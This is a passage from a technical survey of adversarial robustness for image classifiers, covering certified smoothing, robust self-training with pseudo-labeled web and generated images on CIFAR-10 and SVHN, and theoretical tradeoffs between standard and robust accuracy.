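At test time, a smoothed classifier adds fresh noise to the input many times and outputs the class that the network predicts most often. Suppose the network predicts this class with probability 1 − Q(t), where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no perturbation of Euclidean length below s·t can change the output. In the worst case, the inputs that the network assigns to the class lie on one side of a flat boundary. Moving x a distance r toward that boundary lowers t by r/s, and the class keeps its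 majority as long as t stays above zero.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by up to 2/255 moves the image a distance of at most 0.435. Certifying an image against all such changes requires t = 1.74, meaning the network must predict the same class on about 96% of noisy copies. Carmon and colleagues estimate this share from 10,000 copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying an image wrongly.

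For the usual radius of 8/255, t would have to be almost 7, so the network could give a different answer on only about two copies in a trillion. 10,000 copies are too few to establish that, so the certified results are for a much smaller radius than the attack results.

Adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 to 5 points, depending on the radius. At a radius of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. The best earlier certified accuracy at that radius was 63.6%, from an ensemble of networks with only 64.1% standard accuracy.

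### The 2019 results on CIFAR-10

The unlabeled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators assembled by entering keywords into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of that collection. Most of its images belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues gave the classifier they used to select images an eleventh class for everything else.

They also removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images, so that the network wouldn't train on images it would later be tested on. When Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates in an early version of their experiments, their robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher.

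The 500,000 selected images raised robust accuracy by about seven points, to 62.5%, against a 40-step attack with five random starting points. Using 20 starting points lowered this accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggested that the attack had found nearly all the errors.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, retests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack lowers the self-trained network's robust accuracy to 59.5%, but it also lowers that of TRADES, so the gain remains about 6.5 points. The table includes an adversarially pretrained network, which was robustly trained on ImageNet, a larger labeled dataset, before CIFAR-10.

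| Training | Extra images | Standard accuracy | 40-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial pretraining | ImageNet, with labels | 87.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 unlabeled | 86.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 unlabeled | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 unlabeled | 96.4% | 0% | – |

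The evidence from UAT++ is weaker than its place in the table suggests. With a 34-layer network like that of TRADES, UAT++ improved robust accuracy by 5.1 points against a 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points against a much stronger one. The network in the table has 106 layers. Uesato and colleagues used deeper networks because the smaller one couldn't fit the enlarged training set, but they didn't train a deep network on the labeled images alone, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Carmon and colleagues' network, by contrast, is slightly smaller than the TRADES baseline.

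The unlabeled images also removed a form of overfitting. When the network was trained on the labeled images alone, its robust accuracy on new images peaked and then fell, while standard accuracy kept rising. With the unlabeled images added, robust accuracy did not fall late in training. Using only the labeled images and the self-training settings, the final robust accuracy was 50.8%. Switching to the TRADES settings and stopping early raised it to 54.1%.

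Altered copies of the labeled images did not provide the same benefit in robust training as unlabeled images. In ordinary training, AutoAugment, which applies combinations of distortions and color changes, raised standard accuracy from 96.0% to 97.4%, a larger gain than the 0.4 points from unlabeled images. But it made no difference in robust training, where robust accuracy was 47.4% with it and 47.5% without it. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, reached 51.2%, still less than TRADES achieved with early stopping.

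A random 100,000 of the unlabeled images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. With 40,000, robust accuracy was lower than the baseline, probably because the training settings didn't suit so little extra data. Carmon and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings for each amount, so they drew no firm conclusion about the trend. They thought the benefit would probably level off at around 500,000 images with their network and computing budget, and that larger budgets would move this point.

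### Comparison with true labels

The main CIFAR-10 experiment can't measure how much worse pseudo-labels are than true labels, because no one has labeled its 500,000 web images. SVHN allows this comparison because it has labels for all its training images, 73,000 in a core set and 531,000 easier ones in an extra set. Carmon and colleagues replaced the extra set's labels with pseudo-labels and compared the result with a true-label baseline, which used the same robust training with the true labels. Uesato and colleagues ran similar comparisons with far fewer labels.

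The recovered share measures how much of the benefit of labeled data the pseudo-labeled data provide:

recovered share = (pseudo-label accuracy − accuracy without extra data) / (true-label accuracy − accuracy without extra data).

| Experiment | Labels | Extra images | Without extra data | With pseudo-labels | With true labels | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
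| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN, certified | 73,000 | 531,000 | 65.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 94% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The rows use different radii and attacks, so only the shares are comparable between them. Small differences between the shares mean little. In the first row, for example, each accuracy is the median of three runs that varied by a few tenths of a point, so the share could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

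Uesato and colleagues report higher shares of the improvement for their own experiments. They give over 95% for CIFAR-10 in the abstract, and 97.6% for CIFAR-10 and 97.9% for SVHN in the results section. None of these figures matches the share calculated from their accuracies. The last two appear to be ratios of final accuracies, since 54.1/55.5 is about 97.5% and 84.4/86.2 is 97.9%. Such a ratio can be high even if the unlabeled data contribute nothing. On SVHN, it would already be 66.0/86.2, or 77%, for the network trained without unlabeled data.

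They also ran short CIFAR-10 experiments that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.435, robust accuracy was 47.3% without extra data, 66.3% with pseudo-labels and 70.3% with true labels, so pseudo-labels recovered 83% of the gain from true labels. At 0.87, the reported figures are 32.7%, 55.2% and 53.9%, which would mean that pseudo-labels beat true ones. The last two figures are probably swapped, because the text describes a gain of 21 points and self-training that almost matches the true-label baseline. Swapping them back gives a recovered share of 94%.

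The lower share at the smaller radius would make sense if wrong pseudo-labels mainly raise standard error, which makes up more of the robust error when the adversary is weak. But two short experiments can't establish this.

Much of the success seems to come from keeping the pseudo-labels fixed. In Zhai and colleagues' method, the targets change during training, and the recovered share was only 40% with 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, although differences in networks and training may explain part of the gap.

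### Testing the predictions of the Gaussian model

The recovered shares support the theory's main prediction, that additional data can improve robustness almost as much without labels as with them. However, Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiment is an easy test because only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. If wrong labels only weaken the signal, the 531,000 pseudo-labeled images should be worth about 512,000 correctly labeled ones, so the theory predicts hardly any loss. Uesato and colleagues' experiments are harder tests because base classifiers trained on so few labels make more mistakes.

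The experiments compare the robust accuracy reached with the same number of examples, whereas the theorems concern how many examples are needed to reach a given robust accuracy. We therefore can't tell from the recovered share of 94% how many more unlabeled images would close the remaining gap.

The most distinctive prediction, that the gap between robust and standard accuracy widens with the dimension, remains untested. Testing it would require a series of tasks that differ in dimension but are otherwise equally difficult, and neither group tried to construct one. Experiments with particular networks also cannot confirm the lower bound, because it covers every learning rule.

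The theory's prediction that ordinary self-training is enough for robustness fails on images. The theory therefore explains why pseudo-labels can replace true labels, but not why neural networks also need robust training.

### From web images to generated images

In June 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported racist and misogynistic slurs among its keywords. The creators asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 remains a standard test, but the collection that supplied the unlabeled images used in 2019 is no longer available.

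By then, robust self-training had become a common way to improve results on CIFAR-10. Later in 2020, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, by Gowal and colleagues, combined pseudo-labeled web images with larger networks and better training settings. On RobustBench, its 70-layer network reaches 57.1% robust accuracy without the extra images and 65.9% with them.

Generated images have since become the main source of extra training data. Diffusion models learn to produce new images by removing noise from existing ones. The first groups to use them for robust training, in 2021, generated images without specifying a class, so a classifier still had to pseudo-label them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead specified the class of each image and used it as the label.

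Their method keeps several parts of robust self-training. They use the TRADES loss, and for their set of one million CIFAR-10 images they follow Carmon and colleagues in using an ordinary classifier to score the generated images and keeping the top-scoring fifth of each class. They also fix the proportion of original images in every batch. With 50 million generated images and batches that are 20% original, each generated image has a weight of about w = 0.004.

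The table compares the two kinds of extra data under AutoAttack. The results for web images come from RobustBench, and those for generated images come from Wang and colleagues.

| Extra data | 28-layer network | 70-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeled web images (2020) | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated images | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| 50 million generated images | 67.2% | 70.7% |

One million generated images did about as well as the web images, even though later training methods should have given the generated images an advantage. The main benefit of a generator seems to be quantity, since it can produce far more relevant images than Carmon and colleagues could find in the Tiny Images collection. Results kept improving up to 50 million images, which suggests that the point of diminishing returns moved, as they expected.

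This success doesn't fit the Gaussian model's explanation of why robustness needs more data. Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generator only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In the Gaussian model, fitting a generator to n labeled examples and training on its output is itself a learning rule for n examples, so the lower bound applies however much data the generator produces. But on CIFAR-10, generated images improved robust accuracy by more than ten points. The original 50,000 images must therefore contain much more information about robust classification than direct robust training extracts, which means part of the apparent data shortage in 2019 was due to the training methods.

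The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at a radius of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a standard accuracy of 93.7%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it with 300 million generated images, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. The best entry trained with web images dates from 2021 and has 66.6%. All ten entries above it either use generated images or build on networks that do. Carmon and colleagues' network ranks 36th and Uesato and colleagues' ranks 58th. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust networks on this leaderboard, none newer than 2024.

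Research on the method has continued outside the leaderboard. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still start from Wang and colleagues' recipe, but also train the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's. With 50 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0%. Without generated images, a different network reached 57.7%, so most of the progress since 2019 still depends on extra training images.

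More generated data alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. Even with unlimited perfect images, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

They then showed three members of their own team the attacked images that fooled their best network. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the other attacked images, they estimated that human accuracy is also about 90%. Some of the perturbed images no longer looked like their original class, so a radius of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a picture shows.

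Pseudo-labels are still useful when most labels are missing. Wang and colleagues' generator needs labels too, because it learns from labeled examples to produce images of a given class. Yang and colleagues' 2023 method addresses the case where most labels are missing, and its second network plays much the same role as the base classifier in robust self-training.

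## When robust training lowers standard accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unperturbed images than ordinary networks do. Carmon and colleagues' robust network classified 89.7% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack, compared with 96.0% for the base classifier that had labeled its training data. The Gaussian model doesn't predict this loss of accuracy, because in that model any sufficiently accurate linear classifier is also robust.

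### Why the two goals agree in the Gaussian model

An attack lowers a linear classifier's signal ratio by at most ε√d/σ, whatever the classifier's weights. A higher ratio therefore lowers both the standard error and the upper bound on the robust error.

Being "accurate enough" requires a very low standard error, though. In the worked example (d = 10⁶, n₀ = 10, ε = 0.25), an attack can lower the ratio by up to 4.45. A classifier with a standard error of 0.1% has a ratio of 3.09, so its robust error can be as high as 91%. Guaranteeing a robust error of 0.1% requires a standard error of about 2 in 10¹⁴.

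The agreement is also only approximate. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the exact condition for the most accurate classifier to also be the most robust. In the Gaussian model, all nonzero coordinates of μ must have the same size, which must be at least ε. Otherwise the most robust classifier has a somewhat higher standard error. The difference is at most on the order of ε² and shrinks exponentially as the best possible accuracy approaches 100%. For example, with μ = (1.5, 2, 4), a noise variance of 3 and a radius of 1, switching to the most robust classifier lowers robust error from 3.6% to 3.2% and raises standard error from 0.32% to 0.39%.

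Other changes to the model make the conflict larger. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that the conflict is unavoidable when one class is more common than the other, even if the adversary can only move the input a limited Euclidean distance. The attack brings the two classes closer together, so the best boundary moves further toward the rarer class. Suppose each input is a single number, the classes have means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, and 80% of inputs belong to the positive class. If the adversary can move an input by up to 0.5, switching from the most accurate boundary to the most robust one lowers robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises standard error from 11.2% to 13.7%.

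Unequal noise has a similar effect. In the earlier example with noise variances of 0.01 and 1, the most accurate classifier hardly ever errs, while the most robust one has a standard error of about 0.16%. Kumano proves that an adversarially trained transformer still loses some standard accuracy even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the most accurate and most robust classifiers are the same.

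### Conflicts that more data can remove

These conflicts all come from the distribution, so more data can't resolve them. A different explanation for the lost accuracy is that the classifiers are too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a problem in which every linear classifier with low standard error has high robust error, and credits Nakkiran with the idea that a richer family of classifiers would avoid the conflict.

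*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither explanation fits image classification well. People can't see the perturbations, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Neural networks are also flexible enough to fit the whole training set under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that a shortage of data causes the gap.

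To isolate this cause, they study linear regression without noise. The target is now a number, y = xᵀθ*, where θ* is the true parameter vector. Standard error here means the average squared error on unperturbed inputs, and robust error means the average squared error after the worst allowed perturbation. If Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, the standard error of an estimate θ is

(θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*).

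With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many θ fit the data perfectly. The standard estimator is the shortest of them. The augmented estimator is the shortest θ that also fits perturbed copies of the examples with their correct targets.

The extra points can lower standard accuracy even though they are correct and the true θ* fits them. A small example, using the three-dimensional setup of Raghunathan and colleagues, shows this. Let θ* = (1, 0, 1), and let the only labeled example be x = (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The inputs have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second.

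The standard estimator is (0, 0, 1). Only its first parameter is wrong, by 1, so its standard error is 1. Let the adversary add c·(1, 1, −1) to an input, for any c between −1 and 1. This never changes the target, because (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to θ*. One such perturbation turns the labeled example into (1, 1, 0), still with target 1. To fit this point too, the first two parameters must add up to 1, and the shortest solution splits the sum evenly, giving (½, ½, 1). The first parameter is now wrong by only ½, but the second, which was right before, is also wrong by ½. Since the inputs vary much more along the second coordinate, the standard error rises to ¼·1 + ¼·10 = 2.75.

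Raghunathan and colleagues' first theorem separates the benefit of the extra points from their cost:

standard error before − standard error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

Here v is the part of θ* that the extra points newly determine, and w is the part that remains undetermined. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0), so the first term lowers standard error by 2.75 and the second raises it by 4.5. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the enlarged data set determines θ* completely, the second term is zero and extra points can't raise standard error. Extra points can hurt because the estimator minimizes ordinary length, while the error depends on Σ. In this example, they hurt whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

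### The staircase

The same thing happens in curve fitting. Suppose the true function is a staircase that rises by 1 at every whole number, and nearly all inputs are whole numbers. A straight line fits those inputs perfectly. The perturbations move an input slightly to the right along its step, where the true value stays the same but the line keeps rising. Raghunathan and colleagues fit cubic splines, smooth curves made of cubic pieces, and choose the one with the least curvature.

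The ordinary fit is the straight line, but adding perturbed points forces the curve to be flat on each step in the training set. If the examples come only from the lower steps, the curve with the least curvature stays flat after the last of those steps, while the true staircase keeps rising. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of steps, s, the standard error of the augmented fit grows at least in proportion to s, while that of the ordinary fit goes to zero.

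The group's earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), simulated a noisy version of this problem. On unperturbed inputs, robust training did worse than ordinary training with 40 examples but better with 25,000, because the larger sample covered all the steps and the perturbations helped the model learn their shape. When the true function was flat, so that the robust solution was also the simple one, robust training helped at every sample size. It also lowered standard error on the handwritten digits of MNIST, especially when there were few examples.

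### Staying close to the standard estimator

If robust training disturbs directions that matter for standard accuracy, unlabeled inputs can show which directions those are. The average Σ depends only on the inputs, not on their labels. Raghunathan and colleagues' version of robust self-training for linear regression chooses θ in two steps:

1. Keep only the parameter vectors that fit every labeled example exactly and whose predictions no allowed perturbation changes, on labeled or unlabeled inputs.
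2. Among these, choose the one whose predictions on the unlabeled inputs are closest, in average squared difference, to those of the standard estimator.

The standard estimator's predictions are the pseudo-labels. Some are wrong, so the final estimate can differ from them, but only as far as robustness requires.

In the example, the first step again requires the first two parameters to add up to 1. The second step minimizes θ₁² + 10θ₂², which gives (10/11, 1/11, 1). Because the second coordinate has a large variance, changing its parameter increases this sum more than changing the first parameter does, so nearly all of the change goes into the first. The table gives the errors if the inputs are also normally distributed.

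| Estimator | Parameters | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

standard error of robust self-training ≤ standard error of the standard estimator,

and the robust error of robust self-training equals its standard error. The pseudo-labels may come from any estimator that fits the labeled examples, not only the shortest one.

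The reason is geometric. Measure the squared distance between two parameter vectors by the average squared difference between their predictions. The standard error of an estimate is then its squared distance from θ*, and robust self-training projects the standard estimator onto the set of vectors that pass the first step. θ* is in that set, since it fits the labels and the perturbations don't change its predictions. By Pythagoras' theorem,

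standard error before = squared distance moved + standard error after.

In the example, this is 1 = 10/11 + 1/11. The published proof uses longer algebra and swaps the names of two sets of directions, but its conclusion is correct. The robust error equals the standard error because perturbations no longer change any prediction.

### What the theorem assumes

Most of the assumptions are there to ensure that θ* passes the first step.

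- The true function is linear in the inputs, or in fixed features computed from them, as with splines. A neural network learns its features during training, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
- The labels have no noise. With noise, θ* generally doesn't fit the labeled examples exactly, and unlabeled data can't correct the labels. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) gives a lower limit on the error of any method with n labeled and m unlabeled examples in d dimensions. It is on the order of dσ²/n or dR²/(n + m), whichever is larger, where σ² is the noise variance and R limits the size of the true parameters. Unlabeled data reduce only the second quantity.
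- Perturbations never change the true target. In a linear model, every perturbation must therefore be perpendicular to θ*, which excludes the adversary of the Gaussian model. If an adversary could change each coordinate separately, only θ* = 0 would satisfy the condition. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) drops this requirement and finds that standard and robust error conflict even with unlimited data and computing power.
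- The learner has unlimited unlabeled data, or knows Σ and the possible perturbations some other way. With a finite sample, the same projection argument protects the average error on the unlabeled inputs in that sample, but not on new ones.

The assumption about perturbations is also doubtful for images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people, and some of the images no longer looked like their original class.

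### Results on images

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with the 500,000 unlabeled images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. They used ordinary adversarial training as the robust method and tried several adversaries, including one that rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to about 10% of its size. In cells with two figures, the first is standard accuracy and the second is robust accuracy.

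| Adversary | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1/255 | 94.6% | 94.2% / 85.6% | 95.6% / 88.7% |
| Radius 2/255 | 94.6% | 92.7% / 77.9% | 95.2% / 83.5% |
| Radius 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.6% | 95.0% / 73.9% | 95.8% / 75.1% |

Robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training in every row. When trained against small perturbations or rotations, it also beat ordinary training on unperturbed images, as the theorem would predict. At 8/255, the radius most papers use, it recovered only 4.5 of the 7.9 points of standard accuracy that adversarial training had lost. The version with the TRADES loss was more robust but fell further below ordinary training on unperturbed images.

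Robust self-training helped most when labels were scarce, which fits the explanation based on limited data. When only a small part of CIFAR-10 was labeled, it made up to 20% fewer errors on unperturbed images than ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was about 15 points higher than adversarial training's, compared with about 5 points higher when the labeled set was larger.

Two features of the comparison favor robust self-training. Ordinary training didn't use the unlabeled images, and ordinary self-training with them reached 96.4% on the larger network, so the fairer gap at 8/255 is 4.6 points. Robust self-training also weighted the original and perturbed versions of each image equally, while the published baseline at 8/255 trained only on perturbed ones. Giving the original images more weight can by itself raise standard accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum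 of Threat Levels* (2026), sampling unperturbed images more often raised a 28-layer network's standard accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. A smaller network gained on both measures, so the effect on robustness isn't consistent.

In practice, robust networks still tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' accuracy on these images was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Across four leaderboards and 184 networks, only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

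The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks beat that average, with a mean standard accuracy of 93.7%. An ordinary 28-layer network of a type common on the leaderboard reaches 96.0%, and the best ordinary network of any kind reaches 99.5%. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated from their CIFAR-10 experiments that enough data should close the gap. The gap has narrowed considerably since then, but even training on hundreds of millions of generated images hasn't closed it.

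## Data that violates the two-cluster model

The proofs for self-training assume that every unlabeled input comes from one of the two round Gaussian clusters that produced the labeled examples. Images from the web violate this assumption in three ways, each of which causes a different problem: some show none of the classes, some come from a different kind of source, and the images of one class rarely form a single round cluster.

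### Irrelevant inputs

Carmon and colleagues extend the Gaussian model to unlabeled data that are only partly relevant. A share α of the inputs, the relevant fraction, comes from the two clusters. The rest comes from a single cloud around the origin with the same noise, which carries no information about μ. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart, so it pseudo-labels and averages them all. The final classifier is then

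θ_final = αγμ + δ,

where the agreement factor γ counts only the relevant inputs. The noise δ is about as large as before, but the signal is shorter by the factor α. Restoring the old balance takes 1/α² times as many inputs, and the theorem accordingly reads

m ≥ 288ε²√(n₀d)/α²  implies  expected robust error ≤ 10⁻³,

provided that both α²√(d/n₀) and ε²√(d/n₀)/log d exceed a constant. The number of relevant inputs, αm, grows only by a factor of 1/α.

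The theorem's second half shows that this procedure can't do much better. If every coordinate of μ is 1 and m is below a small constant times ε²√(n₀d)/α², the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). The proof shows that the signal ratio is then at most about 2α√(m/n₀) and that ‖θ‖₁ is at least a constant times √d‖θ‖, so an attack subtracts more than the ratio.

For the worked example (d = 10⁶, n₀ = 10, ε = 0.25), the table compares the theorem's formula with a direct calculation for a robust error of 0.1%.

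| Relevant fraction α | Total inputs, formula | Total inputs, direct calculation | Relevant inputs among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 228,000 | 5,900 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,420,000 | 37,000 | 7,400 |

The formula's figures are not guarantees at this size, because the proof subtracts a correction of 0.08/α from its lower limit of 1/6 on γ. The corrected limit is only about 0.007 at α = 0.5 and is negative at α = 0.2. The direct calculation doesn't depend on that correction.

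One factor of 1/α is unavoidable for this kind of averaging, because fewer of the inputs carry signal. The other factor comes from the noise of the irrelevant inputs, and a learner can avoid most of it by filtering. With α = 0.2, suppose the learner averages 5,000 pseudo-labeled inputs to get a rough classifier, then uses it to score 5,000 new inputs and discards those within two standard deviations of zero. This removes about 95% of the irrelevant inputs but only 15% of the relevant ones, and averaging the rest gives a robust error of 0.1%. Filtering therefore uses 10,000 inputs in total instead of 37,000, so the lower bound limits plain averaging but not self-training in general.

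### Irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by replacing varying shares of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from the same web collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes. They used a small network whose robust accuracy without unlabeled data was 52.1%. The benefit of the unlabeled data grew steadily with the share of selected images. It was still noticeable at 50% and close to its full size at 80%. Even the original set was probably only 90% to 95% relevant, since many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

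Completely irrelevant images barely helped adversarial training but did not harm it. The version with certified robustness, however, got worse when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant. Networks seem to need images that resemble those of the task to learn stability, because random web images should have helped adversarial training if any image would do.

Uesato and colleagues compared curated and uncurated images. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images, robust accuracy was 54.1% if the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 and 48.6% if they came from the web. Training without unlabeled images gave 32.5%, so the web images provided about three quarters of the gain that the CIFAR-10 images did. The people who assembled CIFAR-10 rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one object, so even relevant web images differ from it.

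Adding more web images can also lower accuracy. Uesato and colleagues searched by keyword, ranked the results for each class by a CIFAR-10 network's confidence, and kept the top of each list. Going from 200,000 images to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0% under their strongest attack, and standard accuracy from 85.9% to 78.3%. The model trained on the larger set was less robust than the best earlier method without unlabeled data, which reached 52.6%. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater share of irrelevant images.

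In the Gaussian model, if all inputs count equally, the useful size of a data set is the square of the number of relevant inputs divided by the total number of inputs. Suppose the first 200,000 images are all relevant. Adding 300,000 more then reduces the useful size if fewer than 39% of the new images are relevant. Weighting each batch in proportion to the fraction of its inputs that are relevant avoids this loss, which is one reason robust self-training has the unlabeled weight w.

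But irrelevant images may not be the only cause, because the 34-layer network in this comparison may have been too small for so much data. Carmon and colleagues benefited from 500,000 images even with 28 layers, but their selection classifier could reject images outside the ten classes, while Uesato and colleagues' classifier had to assign every image to one of those classes.

### Shifted clusters

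Unlabeled data may contain the right classes but have clusters centered at ±μ̃ instead of ±μ. If the base classifier labels most of these inputs correctly, the average of the pseudo-labeled inputs approaches the direction of μ̃. Its signal ratio on the original task is then at most ‖μ‖/σ times the cosine of the angle between μ and μ̃. In the worked example, robustness requires a ratio of 7.54 out of a possible 17.78, so enough shifted data can produce a robust classifier if the angle is below about 65 degrees.

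Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, prove a general result for unlabeled clusters that are shifted from the labeled ones. They measure the shift as the distance between the centers of a labeled cluster and its matching unlabeled cluster, divided by the distance between the two unlabeled centers. If this ratio is below a constant no larger than ¼, a fixed number of labels and on the order of ε²√d·log d unlabeled inputs give a robust error of at most 1%. In the worst case, a shift of ½ or more gives a robust error of at least 49%. A shift can also help. If every coordinate of μ is at least ε and the shift subtracts ε from each, then with enough unlabeled inputs, shifted data give a classifier at least as robust as unshifted data do. This is because the most robust classifier in the Gaussian model also subtracts ε from each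 coordinate of μ.

Deng and colleagues collected 500,000 images from Bing in a few hours, using keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes. Their base classifier agreed with the collection's own labels only 67.9% of the time, compared with 97% for Carmon and colleagues' images. Robust self-training with the Bing images still reached 59.4% robust accuracy, four points above the best method without extra data and about three below Carmon and colleagues' result. On SVHN, Deng and colleagues added noise to the unlabeled images to make them less similar to the labeled ones, and the benefit shrank as the noise grew.

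*Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the unlabeled inputs to steer the decision boundary away from crowded regions. For n labels and m unlabeled inputs, its bound on standard error beats the usual one for labeled data if the shift is at most on the order of d/n and m is at least on the order of n²/d. For the number of labels not to depend on the dimension, the shift must be at most on the order of 1/d and m at least on the order of d³, which is about 10¹⁸ inputs in the worked example, ignoring constants. The paper's simulation results were much more favorable. In 200 dimensions, ten labels gave 59% standard accuracy, and adding 10,000 unlabeled inputs raised it to 82%, or to 81% if the unlabeled centers moved by half the length of μ.

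### Noise that is stronger in some directions

Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first has mean 2y and variance 1, so it separates the classes well. The second is unrelated to the label and has mean 0 and variance 9. The average squared value is 5 for the first coordinate (4 from the class means and 1 from the noise) and 9 for the second.

Principal component analysis therefore selects the second coordinate, and more unlabeled data make this result more certain. The one label meant to determine the sign is useless, because both signs give a standard error of 50%. With a perturbation radius of ½, this classifier has a robust error of 57%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of 6.7% at the same radius.

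Pseudo-label averaging can succeed here, but only if the base classifier is accurate enough. The noise that remains along the base classifier's direction is now much stronger in the second coordinate, so any weight there tends to persist. With unlimited unlabeled inputs in every round, a base classifier with a standard error of 5% improves to 3.9%, then 3.0%, then 2.5%. One that starts at 12% worsens to 15%, 20% and 28%, and eventually approaches 50%. The threshold is about 8%, and the average of 20 labeled examples exceeds it roughly one time in three.

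Frei and colleagues describe a related 2020 result by Chen and coauthors on mixtures with spurious coordinates. Self-training learns to ignore these coordinates if the base classifier doesn't rely on them much at the start.

In this example, the learner can also use the unlabeled data to fix the problem, by estimating the overall variance of each coordinate. If it divides each weight by that variance after every round, which amounts to linear regression on the pseudo-labels, any base classifier better than chance improves. With d correlated coordinates, however, the learner must estimate a full covariance matrix, which generally takes more than d inputs. Rescaling doesn't help principal component analysis, because every direction then has the same variance.

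### Mistakes on a whole subgroup

A class may also consist of several separate clusters. Suppose three quarters of inputs have mean (10y, 0) and the remaining quarter, a subgroup, have mean (0, 10y), with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. Averaging many correctly labeled inputs gives θ = (7.5, 2.5), which classifies both groups almost perfectly.

Suppose the base classifier is (7.5, −2.5). It classifies nearly all of the main group correctly but misclassifies 99.9% of the subgroup. The main group contributes (7.5, 0) to the average of the pseudo-labeled inputs and the subgroup contributes (0, −2.5), which add up to (7.5, −2.5). Self-training therefore returns the classifier it started with, no matter how much data it uses or how many rounds it runs.

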